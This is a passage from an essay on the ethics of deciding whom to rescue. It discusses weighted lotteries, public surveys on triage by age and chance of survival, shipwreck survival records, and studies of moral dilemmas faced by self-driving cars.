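In a proportionally weighted lottery, each group's chance of rescue equals its share of the people who need it. For David and the five, Taurek could roll a die and give the drug to David on a one and to the five on any other number. On average 4.3 people would survive, compared with 3 if he tossed a coin and 5 if he always saved the five.

Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, argues that a lottery is fair because it gives each person an equal chance when the distributor can't satisfy their equal claims. He later defended weighted lotteries as well. The die fits his equal-chance account if each of the six people is assigned one face. Each of the five then has a better chance of being saved than David only because a win for any one of them saves the other four too.

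Lawlor objects that the weaker side sometimes wins. If one person wins a draw against a million, the rescuer must either let the million die or ignore the result, which would make the lottery a sham. Adams, in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, challenges these lotteries on their own terms, arguing that even the most plausible version fails to treat each person with equal respect. Reich, in *On Giving a Chance to Minorities*, argues only that saving one person instead of five is permissible when a weighted lottery picks the one. She offers the argument partly as guidance for self-driving cars, where the car would hit whoever lost the draw.

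The recent debate is mostly about groups that overlap. Suppose a helicopter can lift Ines and Jo, or Jo and Karl, but not all three. Jo is in both groups, so the three can't have equal chances unless the crew sometimes leaves Jo behind for no reason. *Weighing Up Weighted Lotteries* (Vong 2020) argues that, because of cases like this, anyone who believes in lotteries must accept a weighted one. Such cases are common. A rescuer with 30 casualties and time for ten has millions of possible groups, and nearly all of them overlap with others.

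Vong wants a lottery to satisfy two standards. Comparative fairness concerns how the rescuer treats people's claims relative to one another, and absolute fairness concerns how many claims the rescuer satisfies. His lottery gives each of n people an equal weight of 1/n. It then divides each person's weight among the groups that include them, giving more to groups containing many people whose fate is not already tied to theirs.

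Vong tests his lottery on a case with 1,000 people, in which the rescuer can save numbers 1 to 500, numbers 501 to 1,000, or any two people. He compares it with a lottery based on a proposal by Jens Timmermann, in which the rescuer draws one name, then draws again from the people who could be saved along with that person, and so on. That lottery saves only two people slightly more than half the time, which Vong finds deeply implausible. His own lottery saves one of the groups of 500 about two-thirds of the time.

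Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, change the case so that the rescuer can save any three people instead of any two. Vong's lottery then saves a group of 500 only about a quarter of the time, so it fails the test that he used against Timmermann.

They show that no lottery can pass this test in every case if each person's claim has the same influence on the draw. In their example, a rescuer can save either a group of 500 or two people from a group of 1,000. The 500 hold a third of the claims, so one of the pairs is saved two-thirds of the time. Such a lottery can't always meet even the milder requirement that a larger group have a better chance than a smaller one. Suppose a rescuer can save either Eve and Finn or any three of Ann, Bob, Cat and Dan. Eve and Finn hold two of the six claims, so their chance is one in three. The other four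 claims are split among four possible trios, so each trio has only one chance in six.

Tank and colleagues conclude that absolute fairness is a matter of degree. They measure it by dividing the expected number of survivors by the largest number the rescuer could have saved. In the case with pairs, Timmermann's lottery scores about 0.50 and Vong's about 0.67. In the case with trios, both score about 0.25. If we take the film's best expected result, 0.45, as the maximum, a similar fraction would be 0.85 for the lottery weighted by prognosis, 0.62 for the coin toss and 0.39 for the equalizing lottery.

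These scores measure how many survivors each lottery gives up, but not how much equal treatment is worth. Hausman (2022), in *Constrained Fairness in Distribution*, thinks it is a mistake to build both standards into one formula, and that the right balance depends on what the lottery is for. That seems right, since a town loses little by drawing lots for places at a popular school, where every child still gets an education, but a rescuer who draws lots may save fewer people.

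### Three different refusals

People who say that a machine should never rank lives may want it to ignore personal traits (such as age, wealth or disability), the number of people on each side (as Taurek would), or prognosis. Someone can consistently accept one of these positions and reject the other two.

| Rule | Uses personal traits | Counts people | Uses prognosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival maximization | Only to predict survival | Yes | Yes |
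| Complete lives system | Yes, age | Yes | Yes |
| Coin toss | No | No | No |
| Lottery weighted by group size | No | Yes | No |
| Lottery weighted by prognosis | Only to predict survival | No | Yes |
| Equalizing lottery | Only to predict survival | No | Yes, in favor of the worse prognosis |

Ignoring traits is the most widely accepted of the three, and some laws already require it. It follows from the idea that no one's life is worth more than anyone else's, which Parfit accepts as firmly as Taurek does. They disagree about whether this idea also rules out counting. Taurek thinks sending the ship to the larger group is like sending it to the people with the highest IQs, because in both cases some islanders know they will come last. Parfit replies that putting the rich first gives their lives extra weight, while saving the larger group gives every life the same weight. Parfit has the better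 argument here, because David could change places with any of the five and his life would count for as much as before.

Prognosis is harder to separate from traits because a disability such as cystic fibrosis can lower a person's chance of survival. Someone whose real objection is to discrimination therefore has reason to distrust some uses of prognosis, but no reason to object to saving five people instead of one.

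### Drawing lots in an emergency

The most serious practical objection to lotteries is that more people die. Compared with always going to Spooner, the additional deaths in 1,000 accidents range from about 67 for the lottery weighted by prognosis to about 273 for the equalizing lottery. Lotteries are most popular as tiebreakers, where they lead to almost no additional deaths.

Drawing lots would delay a machine less than a human lifeguard, because a computer can draw a random number in far less than a second. A plain coin toss may even save time, because the robot can set off without first estimating anyone's prognosis, though lotteries that depend on prognosis lose this advantage. The robot must draw only once, because if it drew again whenever its sensors picked up something new, it might turn back halfway and reach nobody.

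People could also try to rig the result. They could improve their chances by looking healthy in a lottery weighted by prognosis, or close to death in an equalizing lottery. Neither would help in a coin toss, though an operator could keep tossing until the preferred person won. Relying on accidents of timing or position instead is not obviously safer. Saunders prefers an artificial lottery to a "natural" one that may be biased, and a robot that goes to whichever swimmer its camera finds first may keep favoring people in bright life jackets.

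A machine can also leave evidence that the draw was honest. Before the robot goes into service, its computer could generate a secret number and give an inspector a digital fingerprint of it, which would not reveal the number but would expose any later change to it. At the scene, the robot would list the people in a fixed order, such as north to south, and combine the secret number with the time of the alarm to choose one. Afterwards, the operator would release the number, and the inspector could check it against the fingerprint and repeat the calculation. This would show whether the operator had drawn twice, but not whether the robot had failed to detect a swimmer and left them out of the draw.

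Even an honest lottery can be hard to accept. Saunders reports considerable public outcry when Brighton and Hove, in England, began allocating school places by lot. People often dislike leaving decisions to chance, even when the decisions are much smaller than whom to rescue.

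## Whom do people choose when patients differ in age and chance of survival?

Many members of the public would toss a coin to choose between two dying patients with almost the same chance of survival, but few would do so otherwise. In May and June 2020, Wilkinson and colleagues asked 763 UK respondents to imagine being an intensive care doctor with one ventilator and two Covid-19 patients, both likely to die without it. Respondents could pick either patient or toss a coin. When one patient had an 80, 40 or 20 percent chance of survival and the other had a 10 percent chance, between 72 and 93 percent of respondents chose the patient with the better chance. When the chances were 51 and 49 percent, about half tossed the coin.

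The patients with 40 and 10 percent chances of survival had nearly the same odds as Spooner and Sarah, so most respondents would presumably have saved Spooner based on prognosis alone. But when two patients had the same chance of survival and the same life expectancy, 71 to 79 percent of respondents chose the younger one, unless the ages were only a year apart. Neither patient had more years to gain, so this looks like support for fair innings, although some respondents may not have believed that a 55-year-old and an 82-year-old had equally long to live. The youngest patient in any of these pairs was 55, so the questions didn't test priority for children.

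The survey also can't show how people weigh youth against a better chance of survival, as Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge, because nearly every question changed one factor and kept the rest equal. Someone who prefers the patient with better odds when ages are equal, and the younger patient when odds are equal, could still choose either one when the younger patient has worse odds. One question did vary both age and frailty. Given a choice between a frail 66-year-old and a less frail 82-year-old, 44 percent chose the older patient and 31 percent chose the younger.

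### Youth against the odds

A conjoint experiment can measure how people weigh age against chance of survival. It shows them pairs of profiles whose attributes vary at random, and researchers infer from the choices how much each attribute matters. Keßler and Krumpal (2025), in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, ran one with 1,998 people in North America and Europe. Respondents imagined sitting on an ethics committee that had one ventilator for two patients, both with virtually no chance of survival without it. The patients were 25, 50 or 75 years old, had a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of survival with the ventilator, and could differ in six other ways, such as vaccination and disability.

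With everything else averaged out, respondents chose a patient with an 80 percent chance of survival 29.9 percentage points more often than one with a 20 percent chance. They chose a 75-year-old 28.3 points less often than a 25-year-old. In these choices, a 60-point difference in the chance of survival mattered about as much as a 50-year difference in age.

If the effects of age and chance of survival simply add together, people would choose a 75-year-old with an 80 percent chance over a 25-year-old with a 20 percent chance about 52 percent of the time. Someone who counts only lives would always choose the older patient. Someone who counts life-years would choose the younger one, whose expected gain is 11.4 years compared with 5.6 for the older, assuming that either would live to 82 if saved. The public's average answer falls between these two rules.

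The chance of survival matters more when the ages are closer. On the same assumption, people would choose a 50-year-old with a 50 percent chance over a 25-year-old with a 20 percent chance about 57 percent of the time. This is the experiment's closest match to Spooner and Sarah, whose chances differ by 34 percentage points and whose ages differ by 25 years in the earlier example.

Two other conjoint experiments found a weaker preference for youth. *The importance of citizenship for deserving COVID-19 treatment* (Helbling, Maxwell and colleagues, 2022) showed one pair of patients to each of about 17,000 people in Germany. *The perceived deservingness of COVID-19 healthcare in the Netherlands* (Reeskens, Roosma and Wanders, 2021) surveyed 1,461 Dutch people but gave both patients the same chance of survival, so it measures the effect of age alone.

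| Experiment | Effect of a better chance of survival | Effect of being older |
|---|---|---|
| Keßler and Krumpal | +29.9 points (80% rather than 20%) | −28.3 points (75 rather than 25) |
| Helbling and colleagues | +26 points (80% rather than 20%) | A penalty of less than 10 points (64 rather than 30) |
| Reeskens and colleagues | Not tested | −13.6 points (77 rather than 27) |

The German ages were closer together, which probably explains part of the difference. Helbling and colleagues also told respondents that the stated chances of survival already took age into account, so they had no reason to count age again as a sign of frailty. The Dutch age gap was as wide as Keßler and Krumpal's, but its effect was half as large. Age may have mattered less because the Dutch profiles included something that provoked people more. Respondents were 31.5 points less likely to choose a patient who had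 gone on holiday to Barcelona against official travel advice.

These averages can combine the choices of people who disagree completely. In *Who Gets the Last Bed?*, Street, Street and Flynn (2021) had 306 Australians allocate the last intensive care bed between patients aged 25 to 85 whose chances of survival were 5, 25 or 50 percent. In the model that treats all respondents alike, a 25-year-old with a 25 percent chance is about as likely to be chosen as a patient just under 70 with a 50 percent chance. If the 25-year-old's chance is only 5 percent, even an 85-year-old with a 50 percent chance is slightly more likely to be chosen, at about 57 percent to 43.

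But a model with three groups of respondents fitted the answers better. About 27 percent of the sample cared most about prognosis, 41 percent cared a great deal about both prognosis and age, and 32 percent chose almost at random. In one pair, a 25-year-old health worker had a 25 percent chance of survival and an unemployed 65-year-old had a 50 percent chance. Nine of the 11 people in the first group who saw this pair chose the 65-year-old, while 13 of the 17 in the second group chose the 25-year-old. These numbers are small, and the patients' jobs and family duties differed too, but the two groups clearly followed different rules.

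The third group is harder to interpret. Its members slightly preferred patients with a 5 percent chance of survival to those with better odds, and Street and colleagues suspect that some of them misread the scale or didn't engage with the task. But they may not all have been careless, since more than half the time they said afterwards that a random draw would have been fairer, about twice as often as people in the other groups.

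### Children as patients and as dependents

In most of these experiments, children count only as patients' dependents, but having dependents strongly affects who is chosen. In the UK, 80 percent of respondents chose a patient with three young children over one with no dependents. In Germany, a patient lost 21 points for having no school-aged children, far more than for being 64. In the Australian model, having a child aged 5 to 12 counted for slightly more than being 25 instead of 85. A respondent who saves a parent may be trying to protect the children, which is a different reason from any of those for saving Sarah.

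A few studies have included children as patients. In *General Public Preferences for Allocating Scarce Medical Resources During COVID-19*, respondents divided ventilators among age groups whose patients had similarly severe symptoms. An equal split would have given each group ten. Respondents gave more to the four groups under 40, including children under 10, and fewer to patients aged 60 or over. This shows a preference for the young in general, but not that people would put a child ahead of a 30-year-old.

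In *Who would you save?*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 253 children aged 5 to 10, and their mothers, to make life-or-death choices between two people who differed in age, sex or both. Even the youngest children did not treat all lives as equal. As children's age increased, they favored younger people more, perhaps because they better understood that old people have less time left, and they favored their own sex less. Mothers favored younger people and females, and their preference for females was strongest when both people were the same age. The preference for youth seems to develop over childhood, which fits a learned norm, though Cao and colleagues think evolved tendencies to care for the young may also contribute.

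People's general opinions are less clear than these choices. De Silva, Bailey and colleagues (2025) write in *A qualitative study to understand public views on the relative value* that evidence suggests people place more social value on health gains for children, whereas standard economic evaluation values a QALY equally whoever receives it. Yet in *Child- versus adult-perspective composite time trade-off valuations for the EQ-5D-Y-3L*, 34 percent of 200 Hungarian respondents agreed that a child's life is more valuable than an adult's, while 38 percent disagreed and 28 percent were neutral. Those who disagreed could still, without contradiction, save a child first for the sake of fair innings.

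None of these studies had people choose between a child with a low chance of survival and an adult with a higher one. The studies that vary the chance of survival use adult patients, and those with children leave it out. The evidence on adults suggests that many people would save Spooner, but a patient's youth could matter much more to them at 12 than at 25.

### When people prefer a coin toss

*Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs* (2026) tests how much benefit people will give up to keep chances equal. In its first experiment, 309 participants could save one endangered person, save another and also help a third party, or flip a coin between the two in danger. When the third party's benefit was only relief from a mild headache, 65.4 percent flipped the coin. When that benefit was larger, 36.6 percent flipped the coin and 58.8 percent chose the better outcome.

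In another experiment, participants decided where to send the only ambulance after two simultaneous crashes. Each driver would be paralyzed without quick treatment, and the second crash had also caused a lesser injury. When that injury was a passenger's bruised ankle, about half the participants flipped a coin. When the passenger stood to lose a finger, about 60 percent sent the ambulance to the second crash and a third still flipped a coin. When the driver stood to lose the finger instead, almost everyone sent the ambulance to that driver. People seem more willing to act on a larger need in one person than on the same injuries split between two people.

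Frances Kamm calls such minor extras "irrelevant utilities," meaning benefits too small to settle a choice between people with much more at stake. Many participants evidently agree with her about headaches and bruises. However, these gains are side benefits in experiments where each of the main victims stands to lose the same thing. A 34-point difference in the chance of staying alive is more than a side benefit. Still, in both the experiments and the UK survey, coin tosses become less popular as the gain from choosing grows.

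Most people also reject Taurek's proposal to toss a coin to decide between saving one person and saving five. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, an earlier survey that Wilkinson and colleagues adapted for the pandemic, the overwhelming majority of respondents sent a lifeboat to the larger group.

People like lotteries even less when they judge them as a general method. Keßler and Krumpal asked respondents to rate eight ways of allocating ventilators from 1 (not fair at all) to 6 (very fair). Random selection got the lowest average, 2.4, and choosing the patient most likely to survive got the highest, 5.0. Youngest first got 4.4. Sickest first got 4.2, although it would often conflict with choosing the patient most likely to survive. Yet in the pairs where respondents could leave the choice to chance, 61.6 percent of respondents did so at least once, though in only 20.3 percent of pairs overall.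 This suggests that many people would use a lottery only in particular cases.

Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery or Triage?*, compared support for a lottery and for selection by medical benefit among 15,380 respondents in 14 countries. Respondents read about a clinic with 500 doses of Covid-19 vaccine for 1,000 nurses. Half read that the clinic would draw names from a container, and the other half read that independent doctors would study the nurses' medical histories and pick those who would benefit most. On a scale from 0 to 100, average agreement that the plan was appropriate was 37 for the lottery and 61 for the doctors' selection.

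The doctors' plan scored higher in every country, but support for the lottery ranged from 21 in Chile to 62 in India, with 34 in the UK, 50 in the United States and 61 in China. The comparison probably favours the doctors' plan, because the description lets respondents assume that experts can tell which nurses would benefit most. Thomas and colleagues accept that this may be difficult. Missing out on an early vaccine is also much less serious than missing out on a ventilator, so these scores are only indirect evidence about rescue.

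Thomas and colleagues describe experiments in which Dutch university students decided which of two patients would get the only hospital bed. Both patients would die without treatment. Most students thought the patients equally deserving, and 36 percent considered a coin flip fair, but only 17 percent used one. The rest chose a patient themselves, even though many of them had just said that neither deserved the bed more.

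### Women and children first

Survey respondents choose between strangers and risk nothing themselves, whereas people in a shipwreck may die if they let others go first. When the Titanic sank in 1912, 70 percent of the women and children survived, compared with 20 percent of the men, and the evacuation became the standard example of "women and children first." Elinder and Erixson (2012), in *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters*, checked whether the Titanic was typical, using records of more than 15,000 people in 18 disasters between 1852 and 2011.

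Women had a clear survival advantage over men on only two of the 18 ships studied, the Titanic and HMS Birkenhead, and a clear disadvantage on 11. On the 16 ships other than the Titanic and the Lusitania, which other researchers had already studied, 17.9 percent of women and 34.6 percent of men survived. Crew members were 18.7 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers, although their duty was to get the passengers off. Children appear to have had the lowest survival rate, but figures for them exist for only nine of the 16 ships.

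Survival rates are only indirect evidence of who gave way. Men are stronger on average, and people on a listing ship had to climb stairs and push through debris to reach the boats, so women might have died more often even if some men gave way. Elinder and Erixson accept that a small gap would be ambiguous, but they take one this large as evidence that men rarely followed the norm. That seems reasonable for women, but it is less convincing for children, because a small child may drown even when everyone nearby is trying to save them.

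Captains ordered "women and children first" on five of the 18 ships, which may have affected who survived. In the analysis that Elinder and Erixson consider most reliable, the order improved women's survival relative to men's by 9.6 percentage points, although a simpler version found almost no effect. On the Titanic, the best-known example of the norm, officers reportedly shot at men who disobeyed. If they did, enforcement explains a good deal of why the norm was followed there.

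All this is weak evidence about what people think is right, because a man who takes a seat in a lifeboat may believe he ought to give it up. The records show that people often won't follow a rule that could kill them, which is a reason to have someone else apply it. Because a lifeguard isn't competing with the swimmers for a place, the records don't show whom a lifeguard should reach first.

### From choices to a rule

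Stated choices have a different weakness, which is that people don't have to stand by the result. In *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent*, laypeople and clinicians often made choices that conflicted with their own stated preferences. Younger people also gave higher ratings to policies that favored the young, which looks like self-interest. But age differences don't always fit that explanation. In the Dutch study, every age group preferred the youngest patient for intensive care. For vaccines, people under 40 favored a 77-year-old over a 27-year-old, while people over 60 favored the 27-year-old.

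The options and the wording affect the answers too. Reeskens and colleagues deliberately offered no coin toss, to force respondents to make trade-offs, so nobody could say that the patients should have equal chances. At the end, 49 people voiced concerns about the exercise. Cao and colleagues found that asking whom to save, rather than whom to leave behind, changed the strength of the preference for younger lives, although the outcome is the same. In nearly all of these studies, respondents knew the exact chances of survival, which no real rescuer knows.

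Even a stable and widely shared preference may be a bad basis for a rule. German respondents were 10 points less likely to choose an immigrant with a residence permit than a citizen, and 18 points less likely to choose someone with a criminal record. In the Netherlands, an unemployed patient was 23.4 points less likely to be chosen than a nurse. The effects of a criminal record and unemployment were larger than the effect of age in the same experiments. If popularity were enough to justify priority for the young, it would also justify giving the unemployed lower priority.

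The preference for better odds has stronger support. It appears in all of these experiments that varied the chance of survival, 90 percent of the UK respondents held to it behind the veil of ignorance, and independent arguments support it. Surveys can help with details those arguments leave open, such as how small a difference in prognosis should count as a tie. In the UK, about half the respondents treated a difference of two points as a tie, but at least seven in ten acted on a difference of ten.

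## What do surveys about self-driving-car crashes show?

The largest survey of life-and-death choices was about what a machine should do, rather than a doctor. On the Moral Machine website, visitors chose which way a driverless car with failed brakes should go when somebody would die either way. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analyzed almost 40 million choices that about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made there (*The Moral Machine experiment*, 2018).

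### How the Moral Machine worked

In each dilemma, the car either stayed on course and killed one group or swerved and killed another, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they thought was better. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters including a baby in a stroller, an elderly man, a doctor, a homeless person and a dog.

A session had 13 dilemmas, one of them entirely random. The other 12 tested six factors, with two dilemmas each for age, sex, fitness, social status, species (people or pets) and group size. In every dilemma, the site also randomly varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

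In the dilemmas about number, the site put the same characters on both sides and added at least one more to one side. A visitor might have to choose between saving one man and saving another man and a girl. This is close to the case of the two rocks, where Kamm and Scanlon let an extra person break the tie. In the dilemmas about age, both groups were the same size. Visitors therefore had to weigh age against number only in the random dilemma, so we can learn little from the main results about how many older people they would sacrifice for one child.

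The effect of a factor is the difference between two percentages. For age, visitors spared the younger group 49 percentage points more often than the older group. Since the car always spared exactly one group, the two percentages add up to 100, so visitors spared the younger group about 74.5 percent of the time and the older group about 25.5 percent.

That figure is large partly because the groups in these dilemmas always differed in age. Awad and colleagues expected the figure to halve if the data also included, with equal weight, dilemmas with two groups of the same kind. A survey that draws each person's age independently will therefore find a smaller effect, even if its respondents care about age just as much.

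### What people chose

Respondents' three strongest preferences were for saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences for saving pedestrians who crossed legally, women, fit people and people of high status.

"Younger" covered children against adults, adults against the elderly, and children against the elderly. Visitors spared a girl who was alone on her side 15 percentage points more often than an adult who was alone. This comparison doesn't come from direct choices between a girl and an adult, but it suggests that much of the 49-point effect was reluctance to spare old people. The age gap between Sarah and Spooner may matter less to people than the 49-point figure implies.

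Awad and colleagues also compared 130 countries and found three broad groups. The preference for the young was much weaker in an Eastern group, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, than in a Western group of North American and many European countries. It was strongest in a Southern group of Latin American countries, France and some places with French influence. People in more individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the larger number.

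The website's visitors chose to take part, and most of those who gave their details were college-educated men in their 20s or 30s. Reweighting the American answers to match the US population barely changed the results, which suggests that the imbalance in age and sex had little effect. But reweighting can't correct for other differences between people who visit such a website and people who don't.

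Some of the answers are hard to defend, such as "prioritizing dogs over criminals," which Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher, criticized in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*. Two features of the survey's design matter more for rescue: everyone the car hit was certain to die, and respondents could not answer that the car should ignore age or sex.

### Letting people choose equal treatment

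Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program driverless cars. Roughly half had to pick a side, for example by killing men to save women or the reverse, and their answers closely matched those in the Moral Machine survey. The others could also choose to "treat the lives" of the two groups equally. In the choice between men and women, 87.7 percent of those who had to pick a side saved women, but 97.9 percent of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

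Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. In another of Bigman and Gray's studies, 89.9 percent of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to a car that also considered age, sex and status. They also argue that if the Moral Machine had made people choose between Black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that people want racist cars.

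The Moral Machine's creators replied that the third option was attractive because only the first two mentioned killing. They argued that it could just as accurately have been worded to say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people." Bigman and Gray had already tried a wording between these extremes, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. With that wording, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 points on half the questions, though it generally remained the majority view.

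The reply also reported new data from 585,531 visitors who, after their 13 dilemmas, had used sliders to show how much each factor should matter. They could set a slider in the middle to treat both sides equally. The middle was the most common setting for sex, fitness and status, even though the same people had favored high-status characters in the dilemmas. It was not the most common setting for age, which is decent evidence that the preference for the young doesn't come only from forcing people to choose. But each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier answers, which probably pulled the final settings towards those answers.

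Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that "treat them equally" doesn't tell a car what to do, because impartiality only rules out certain reasons for a decision. They offered 102 people three impartial ways to decide: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim from one accident to the next. Each question paired one of these with two options that each favored one kind of victim.

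| Study | Impartial option | Chose it for a child and an elderly person | Chose it for a man and a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, first study | Treat their lives equally | 77.3% | 97.9% |
| Bigman and Gray, second study | Ignore personal features | 61.1% | 92.6% |
| Paulo and colleagues | Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 41.2% | 89.5% |

Fewer people chose to have cars ignore age when the option said more explicitly what would happen, while the share who chose to have them ignore sex hardly changed. The last sample is small, but it seems safe to say that people firmly want cars to ignore sex and are divided about age.

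The Moral Machine's result could come from a divided public. Suppose 49 percent of visitors always spared the younger group and the other 51 percent ignored age. The second set would spare younger and older groups equally often, so the overall effect would be exactly 49 points. The figure is therefore compatible with a slight majority who would ignore age if they could, but it can't show how many such people there were.

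People may be more divided over saving the greater number than these studies suggest. Matros, Bilen and Matros (2026), in *Equal Chances or Fewer Victims?*, report three experiments on crashes that pit one life against many. They found robust support for giving passengers and pedestrians a 50:50 chance of survival, which is in effect Taurek's coin toss. Earlier surveys found that most people would send a lifeboat to the larger group. The results may differ because choosing between a passenger and pedestrians also means deciding whether a car should protect its owner, a question that doesn't arise with a lifeboat.

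### Passengers, pedestrians and onlookers

People's answers depend on the role they imagine themselves in. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, asked 325 people in Germany to judge crashes as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. The car could either hit an obstacle and kill its one passenger, or kill one, two, five or ten pedestrians. Whatever the number of pedestrians, those who imagined being a pedestrian were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who imagined being the passenger were the least willing. All three groups became more willing as the number of pedestrians rose. With five or more, the pedestrian and observer groups no longer differed significantly, because nearly everyone in both would sacrifice the passenger.

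Across experiments by Mayer and colleagues, most respondents agreed that a car should sacrifice their own life to save several others. The researchers used indirect questioning to check whether respondents were only trying to look good, and found no sign of it.

Self-interest can have a fairly small effect on people's choices, even with one life on each side. In the first study in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019), 32.4 percent of people who imagined being the passenger would sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 22.8 percent of those who imagined being the pedestrian. The time allowed to answer made a bigger difference. People sacrificed the pedestrian in 21.5 percent of cases when they had five seconds and 36.5 percent when they had 30 seconds.

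Scientific American describes earlier studies in which people thought a car should value passengers and pedestrians equally but would rather buy one that put passengers first. Someone choosing a car for themselves knows who will be inside it, like Taurek's islanders who know where they live.

### When nobody is certain to die

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced certain death with a chance of serious injury or death. American participants programmed a car in which they were the driver. It could swerve into a tunnel wall, which endangered them, or continue towards five pedestrians.

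In the first experiment, the driver and the pedestrians faced the same risk, which ranged from 10 to 90 percent. Most of the 94 participants chose the wall, but fewer did so as the risk rose. The number of expected injuries can't explain the decline, because the pedestrians' expected injuries are five times the driver's at every level of risk. People seem more willing to put themselves at risk for others when they are less likely to die.

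A second experiment, with 276 people, varied the two risks separately. Participants were more willing to swerve when the pedestrians' risk was high and less willing when their own risk was high. In a third, 111 people stated how high the pedestrians' risk would have to be before the car should swerve. If each of the five pedestrians faces the stated risk, a driver who minimizes expected injuries would swerve once that risk exceeded a fifth of their own, or 10 percent if their own was 50 percent. A driver who compared themselves with one pedestrian at a time would wait until the risks were equal. The average threshold rose with the driver's risk but was always below it. That average includes both people who would always swerve and people who never would.

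These preferences were also easy to influence. In the last experiment, de Melo and colleagues told 200 people what earlier participants had supposedly chosen. Those who heard that most had swerved were more likely to swerve themselves.

### The statistical trolley problem

Every self-driving car chooses how fast to go and how much room to leave on each side, and each choice slightly changes who is in danger. Few cars will ever have to choose between two groups of people just before a crash, but Azim Shariff, one of the Moral Machine's creators, told Inside Science that driverless cars will be "constantly making decisions that redistribute risk." The effect is negligible on a single trip, but over many millions of trips it determines which people die. Researchers call this the statistical trolley problem.

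In an invented example, an empty driverless car travels between a car with five people in it and a car with one. A collision would kill everyone in the car that was hit, and the driverless car can't hit both. In the middle of the gap, its chance of hitting each car is two in a billion. If it moves a little towards the lone driver, its chance of hitting the car with five people halves and its chance of hitting the lone driver doubles. These are the results of a billion such trips.

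| Position | Collisions | Deaths in full cars | Deaths of lone drivers | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 4 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Nearer the lone driver | 5 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Keeping the car in the middle minimizes collisions, while moving it over minimizes deaths but harms two more lone drivers, so either position favours some people over others. The same is true of speed, because slowing down near a school protects children but may slightly raise the passengers' risk of being hit from behind.

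In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) asked 1,807 people in Germany to place a driverless car in one of 99 positions between two other vehicles. The chance of a collision was very small and was lowest in the middle, but any collision would kill everyone involved. When both other vehicles held one person, participants put the driverless car almost exactly in the middle. When one held more, they moved the car away from the fuller vehicle by about two positions for each extra person. With five people on one side and one on the other, that adds up to roughly nine positions, which still leaves the lone driver a good deal of room.

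Participants who imagined sitting in the driverless car made much the same choices, although leaving the middle raised their own risk. In a follow-up with 108 of them, 92 percent knew the middle was safest for them. Their choices seem more generous than the wish to buy a self-protecting car, but the risk was tiny and imaginary. Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the study with participants who lose real money whenever the car they imagine riding in crashes.

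Cultural differences may also be smaller for everyday risk. In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) compared almost 11,000 people in eight countries and found very similar preferences. In every country, the vast majority did not simply minimize the chance of an accident. The Moral Machine's country groups differed most over age, sex and status, so these traits may divide people across cultures more than risk itself does.

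Manufacturers have considered these choices too. Krügel and Uhl describe Google patents for cars that weigh each possible harm, including harm to pedestrians, by its probability. Another patent covers a car that protects itself by keeping farther from a truck on one side, even if that brings it closer to a small car on the other.

### From crashes to rescues

Visitors to the Moral Machine were only slightly reluctant to make the car swerve towards someone new. Their preference for staying on course was 6 points, which means they chose it about 53 percent of the time. Frank and colleagues also reversed which person would die if the car did nothing, and this made no significant difference. If people cared a great deal about the distinction between killing someone and failing to save them, both effects should have been larger. Most respondents seem to have treated these crashes as choices about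 whom to save, so their answers may carry over to rescue better than moral theory would suggest.

Impartiality is the exception. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, 76 percent chose the impartial option when it meant staying on course, against 67 percent when it meant choosing at random. Staying on course spares people from picking a victim. A lifeguard has no equivalent default course, so anyone who wants a rescuer to ignore age has to accept a lottery or some other rule, such as going to the nearest swimmer.

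Findings about chances of survival are harder to apply to rescue. Suppose a car must hit one of two cyclists. One wears a helmet and has a 40 percent chance of dying if hit, and the other has no helmet and an 80 percent chance. Being spared raises the first cyclist's chance of survival by 40 percentage points and the second's by 80, so survival maximization means hitting the one with the helmet. Priority to the worst-off leads to the same choice, because the more vulnerable cyclist also gains more from being spared.

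In the film these two rules can conflict, because the person with the poorer odds gains less from rescue. The participants in de Melo's experiments who protected pedestrians at high risk could have been following either rule, so their answers don't show what they would do about Sarah's 11 percent chance of survival. The ventilator surveys are a much better guide, because they varied the chance of survival with help.

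Crash surveys also involve questions of blame and ownership, which don't distinguish between two swimmers caught in the same current. Pedestrians may have crossed illegally, and passengers chose to travel in the car that endangers everyone else. In Bigman and Gray's second study, 53.1 percent of respondents wanted the car to favor people who obeyed the law, even though they could have chosen to have it ignore whether people had done so.

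The everyday version of the problem is closer to rescue than the crash is. A coast guard with one lifeboat has to choose where to keep it. Moving it a mile north does not itself harm anyone, but over the years more people will drown in the south and fewer in the north. Krügel and Uhl's participants moved away from the fuller car without getting too close to the other one. They would presumably want the boat nearer the busier beach, though perhaps not so near that it could never reach the quiet one in time.

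## Are robots expected to rescue by different rules than people?

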